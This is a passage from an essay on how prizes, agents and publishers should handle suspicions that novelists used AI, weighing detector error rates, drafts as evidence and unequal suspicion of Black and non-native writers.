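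Some of his examples don't involve provenance. He is right that people would think less of a non-fiction book if they learned it was full of errors, but errors are faults in a book whoever wrote it. The invented memoir fails as testimony because its author vouched for events that never happened. A novelist doesn't claim that the events in a novel happened. Still, Orélien himself left Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, and some readers may have trusted his descriptions of exile more for that reason. If a machine supplied some of those descriptions, those readers would want to know which.

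Michel says that the quality of AI art is largely irrelevant to him, because his time is limited and people have already written more great books than he will ever read. That is a good reason for him to avoid machine-written novels and to want them labelled, but not a reason for anyone else to avoid them. He also objects to authors who hide their use of AI because they know that disclosure would hurt sales. Entangled Text reports that Coral Hart, who told *The Guardian* that she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises authors not to disclose it. Her advice supports Michel's suspicion about motives, but this complaint is about deceiving customers, not about the novels.

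People who would judge the page alone can argue that a reviewer who has read a whole novel knows more about whether it works than someone who has seen its score. In *AI art is art*, Gupta (2026) proposes that people look harder at AI-assisted work instead of labelling it, for example by having art teachers judge the gap between the brief and the finished image. But the brief isn't in the image, so even this test uses some knowledge of how the work was made.

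The Commonwealth Foundation faced a similar choice in June, after people alleged that AI had written some of the winning entries in its short story prize. It cleared the winners after asking them for drafts and outlines. McLennan (2026), in *AJ Chronicles*, compares such checks to doping tests and complains that the foundation cared more about how the stories were written than about which was best.

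Judging a novel only by its text also has a practical advantage, because a false accusation then does no harm. A jury that doesn't care whether Orélien used AI has no reason to investigate him, and he has nothing to disprove. But juries and publishers may have good reasons to care about AI use that have nothing to do with how well he writes.

### What a prize or a contract can require

A literary prize can require human authorship without implying that machine-written novels are bad, just as a marathon can disqualify someone for cycling the course without implying that she cycles badly. The Goncourt pays only about ten euros, but winning it can add hundreds of thousands of sales. A novelist who spends four years on her sentences can fairly object to competing with someone who has a model write his, if the rules forbid it.

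For the same reason, the organisers should announce the rule in advance and check every entry alike. According to Murua, the Goncourt goes to the author of "the best and most imaginative prose work of the year". A juror who judges a book by its content could emphasise "best", while one who considers who or what wrote it could emphasise "author". A clear rule would settle which reading applies, and different prizes could choose different rules. Qué!'s *Boréal rompe con Thélyson Orélien por usar IA* (2026) reports that France gained a prize for books written with AI in the same week that Boréal dropped Orélien.

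Contracts can be stricter. O'Keefe's agency forbids clients to use AI in creating their work, except for background research, so a machine-written chapter would break the agreement regardless of its quality. Publishers have a financial reason to want such terms, because US copyright law doesn't protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, as SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) points out. Gupta adds that the US Copyright Office doesn't consider prompts alone to be enough. A publisher could therefore pay for exclusive rights to even a very good novel and be unable to stop others from copying parts of it.

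Boréal's complaint was also about honesty, since it said Orélien had repeatedly assured it that he hadn't used AI. If he misled Boréal, it had a reason to end the relationship however good the novel was. Even if he didn't, the novel's good reviews don't help him much, because nobody accused him of writing badly.

### How often detectors are wrong

A rule about authorship is unfair if it is enforced unreliably. Peter Singer's journal uses the AI detector Pangram, and he bases his confidence in it on a 2025 study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas. They tested Pangram, two other commercial detectors (GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and an open-source one on 1,992 human-written passages and matching machine-written ones, covering news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. Singer reports that for medium and longer texts, Pangram's rates of false alarms and of missed AI text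 were both "essentially zero".

Singer acknowledges that none of the passages came from an academic article, although he sees no obvious reason why the results wouldn't carry over. The study did include novels, so it may be better evidence for publishers of fiction than for his own journal. But it compared human passages with machine-written ones, and people often suspect novelists of mixing the two. Anyone applying the study to Orélien would also need to know whether the results hold for French.

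An "essentially zero" false-alarm rate also leaves some room for error. If a detector made no mistakes on 1,992 human passages, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 15 in 10,000. This upper limit comes from a statisticians' rule of thumb, which is to divide three by the number of tests.

The 2026 tests by Desai and colleagues also suggest that good detectors rarely flag human writing. Short texts can be much harder to classify. *Articles of Faith* (Avis, 2026) describes a Georgetown study in which GPT-5 correctly picked the AI-written political post from a pair 66.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for people. GPT-5 is an older, general-purpose model, and a novel gives a detector far more text to work with.

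Udo Schuklenk, the bioethicist who wants editors to stop policing authorship, doesn't trust detectors for this purpose. His doubts and Singer's confidence are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Singer would use a detector to check what authors disclose about their role, at a journal that accepted machine-written papers. A false alarm there would lead to a dispute over a label, whereas one about a novel can end the writer's career before their first book comes out. The same error rate might be acceptable for checking disclosures but not for accusing novelists.

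If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written manuscripts, a publisher that scans 10,000 of them will wrongly suspect 50 authors. The publisher's trust in a flag should also depend on how many machine-written manuscripts it receives. The table adds machine-written manuscripts to the 10,000 human-written ones and assumes that the detector catches 95% of the machine-written ones.

| Machine-written manuscripts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged authors who are innocent |
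|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

Flags are least reliable where few people cheat. But the number of innocent authors flagged is the same in every row, and a publisher that knows its flags are right 99% of the time may be less willing to listen to those authors. At the false positive rate Pangram reports for itself, 0.01%, one innocent author would be flagged instead of 50.

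An average rate can also hide large differences between writers. Chua points out that adding unmistakably human text to a test lowers the measured false-alarm rate. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 human texts in a test are full of slang and spelling mistakes, and all 50 false alarms are among the other 1,000. The overall rate is 0.5%, but the rate for people whose writing resembles those 1,000 texts is 5%.

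A detector's false-alarm rate for passages doesn't translate directly into a rate for books. Friedman (2026) says in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* that Pangram marks particular parts of a manuscript, and might judge seven paragraphs of a chapter human and the next 18 AI-written. If a detector checks 300 passages in each novel and has a 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 3% of human-written novels will contain at least one false alarm. An editor should therefore give little weight to one flagged passage, but much more if the detector flags the novel from beginning to end.

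Mertens's case raises a further problem because the detectors disagreed. Schmidt wonders why Pangram flagged the novel if two others hadn't. The other two may miss more machine-written text, which would make their results weak evidence that a person wrote the book, and O'Keefe gave them only portions of it. Pangram may also have been wrong, and the three results don't show which explanation is correct.

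### What drafts can prove

Writers were outraged that a detector's score counted for more than Mertens's 11 drafts. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, thinks drafts prove little either way. A writer who is stuck can give a model their notes and half-finished manuscript and ask it to fix a plot hole or the pacing. The drafts would be real, but the model could still have written much of the final text. Friedman adds that writers with plenty of notes can use AI more effectively, so notes don't suggest that a writer worked alone.

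Old drafts are an exception. Orélien's French publisher said that he finished a draft in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT's release. If a reliably dated copy contained the sentences in the published book, it would be excellent evidence that ChatGPT and its successors hadn't written them, though it wouldn't cover anything he added or changed later. Chua thought that only something like handwritten notes from before 2022 could clear him, but someone who began a first novel in 2024 can't have notes or drafts of it that old.

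Orélien's drafts may have harmed him, since Friedman reports that Boréal found its evidence of AI use in early versions of the manuscript. Metadata differs from a detector's score because it records something about how a file was made, while the score is based on how the prose reads. But Boréal said only that AI had a part in the writing process, which could mean anything from checking the spelling to drafting whole chapters. A critic deciding how much credit Orélien deserves would need to know how he used it.

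The Commonwealth Foundation accepted drafts and outlines as a defence, and O'Keefe didn't. The two decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the foundation needed a reason to take prizes away from winners it had already chosen, while O'Keefe needed a reason to go ahead with asking publishers to risk their money. When nobody can establish what happened, the result depends on who has the burden of proof, which usually falls on a new novelist trying to sell a manuscript.

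Friedman (2026) predicts in *Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End* that public accusations will become rare because agents and publishers now scan manuscripts before anyone else can. She says Pangram is not always right but is right often enough to be useful to them. Less than a month later, a scan of that kind led to the dispute over *Wild Horse Country*, which was still unpublished. Earlier scanning may spare publishers some embarrassment, but it doesn't give an innocent writer a better way to answer a flag. A lawsuit would be slow and expensive, and Friedman knows of nobody who has come forward to bring one.

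It would help if publishers treated a flag as a reason to ask questions. Friedman suggests telling the writer that AI seems to have been involved and asking how they used it. The editor could also show the writer the flagged passages and have a second person review the answer. This works better if the contract allows some uses of AI, because a writer who would be penalized for admitting any use has little reason to be candid.

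### Who comes under suspicion

*Rentrée littéraire 2026* (Chauvin, 2026) reports that Orélien, who is Black, called the accusations a racist campaign. He also said that he had suffered many racist attacks since arriving in France to promote the book, though not from readers. His defenders and critics argued over whether his accusers had targeted him because of his race and his book's sympathy for migrants. Liz Courquet-Lesaulnier has argued more generally that suspicion of AI use falls unequally on Black writers.

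One group of authors can face more false accusations than another even if a detector is equally accurate for both, because people choose which books to scan. Suppose volunteers scan 2,000 books by Black authors and 1,000 by white authors, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of each. The volunteers will falsely accuse ten Black authors and five white ones. If they chose from equal numbers of books by each group, they will also catch a larger share of the Black authors who did use AI. A prize jury can avoid this by scanning every book on its list or none.

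Whether Orélien's accusers chose him fairly is a separate question from whether he used AI. Dismissing their claim because of their motives would be a genetic fallacy. Even if Boréal's evidence is right, it doesn't show that the accusers would have scanned the same novel by a white author. Orélien's past plagiarism is a reason to give his denial less weight, but it isn't evidence that a machine wrote this book.

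In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of the time looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. Friedman complains that critics of detection often rely on outdated information, and this result doesn't show that Pangram has the same bias. But it does show why a publisher should ask for error rates for different groups of writers, not just an average.

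Even a perfect detector could leave these writers worse off, because they have more reason to use AI for help with the language. O'Keefe says she can't represent work that is "AI generated or enhanced", which may include a book whose author asked a model to correct her idioms. Avis describes French twins in Utah who used ChatGPT and Google Translate to help write an English memoir based on journals they had kept for years. Two podcasters said a detector had rated the memoir 86% AI, and a university shop stopped selling it. The score may well have been right about the English wording, but it couldn't show whether the memories were the twins' own.
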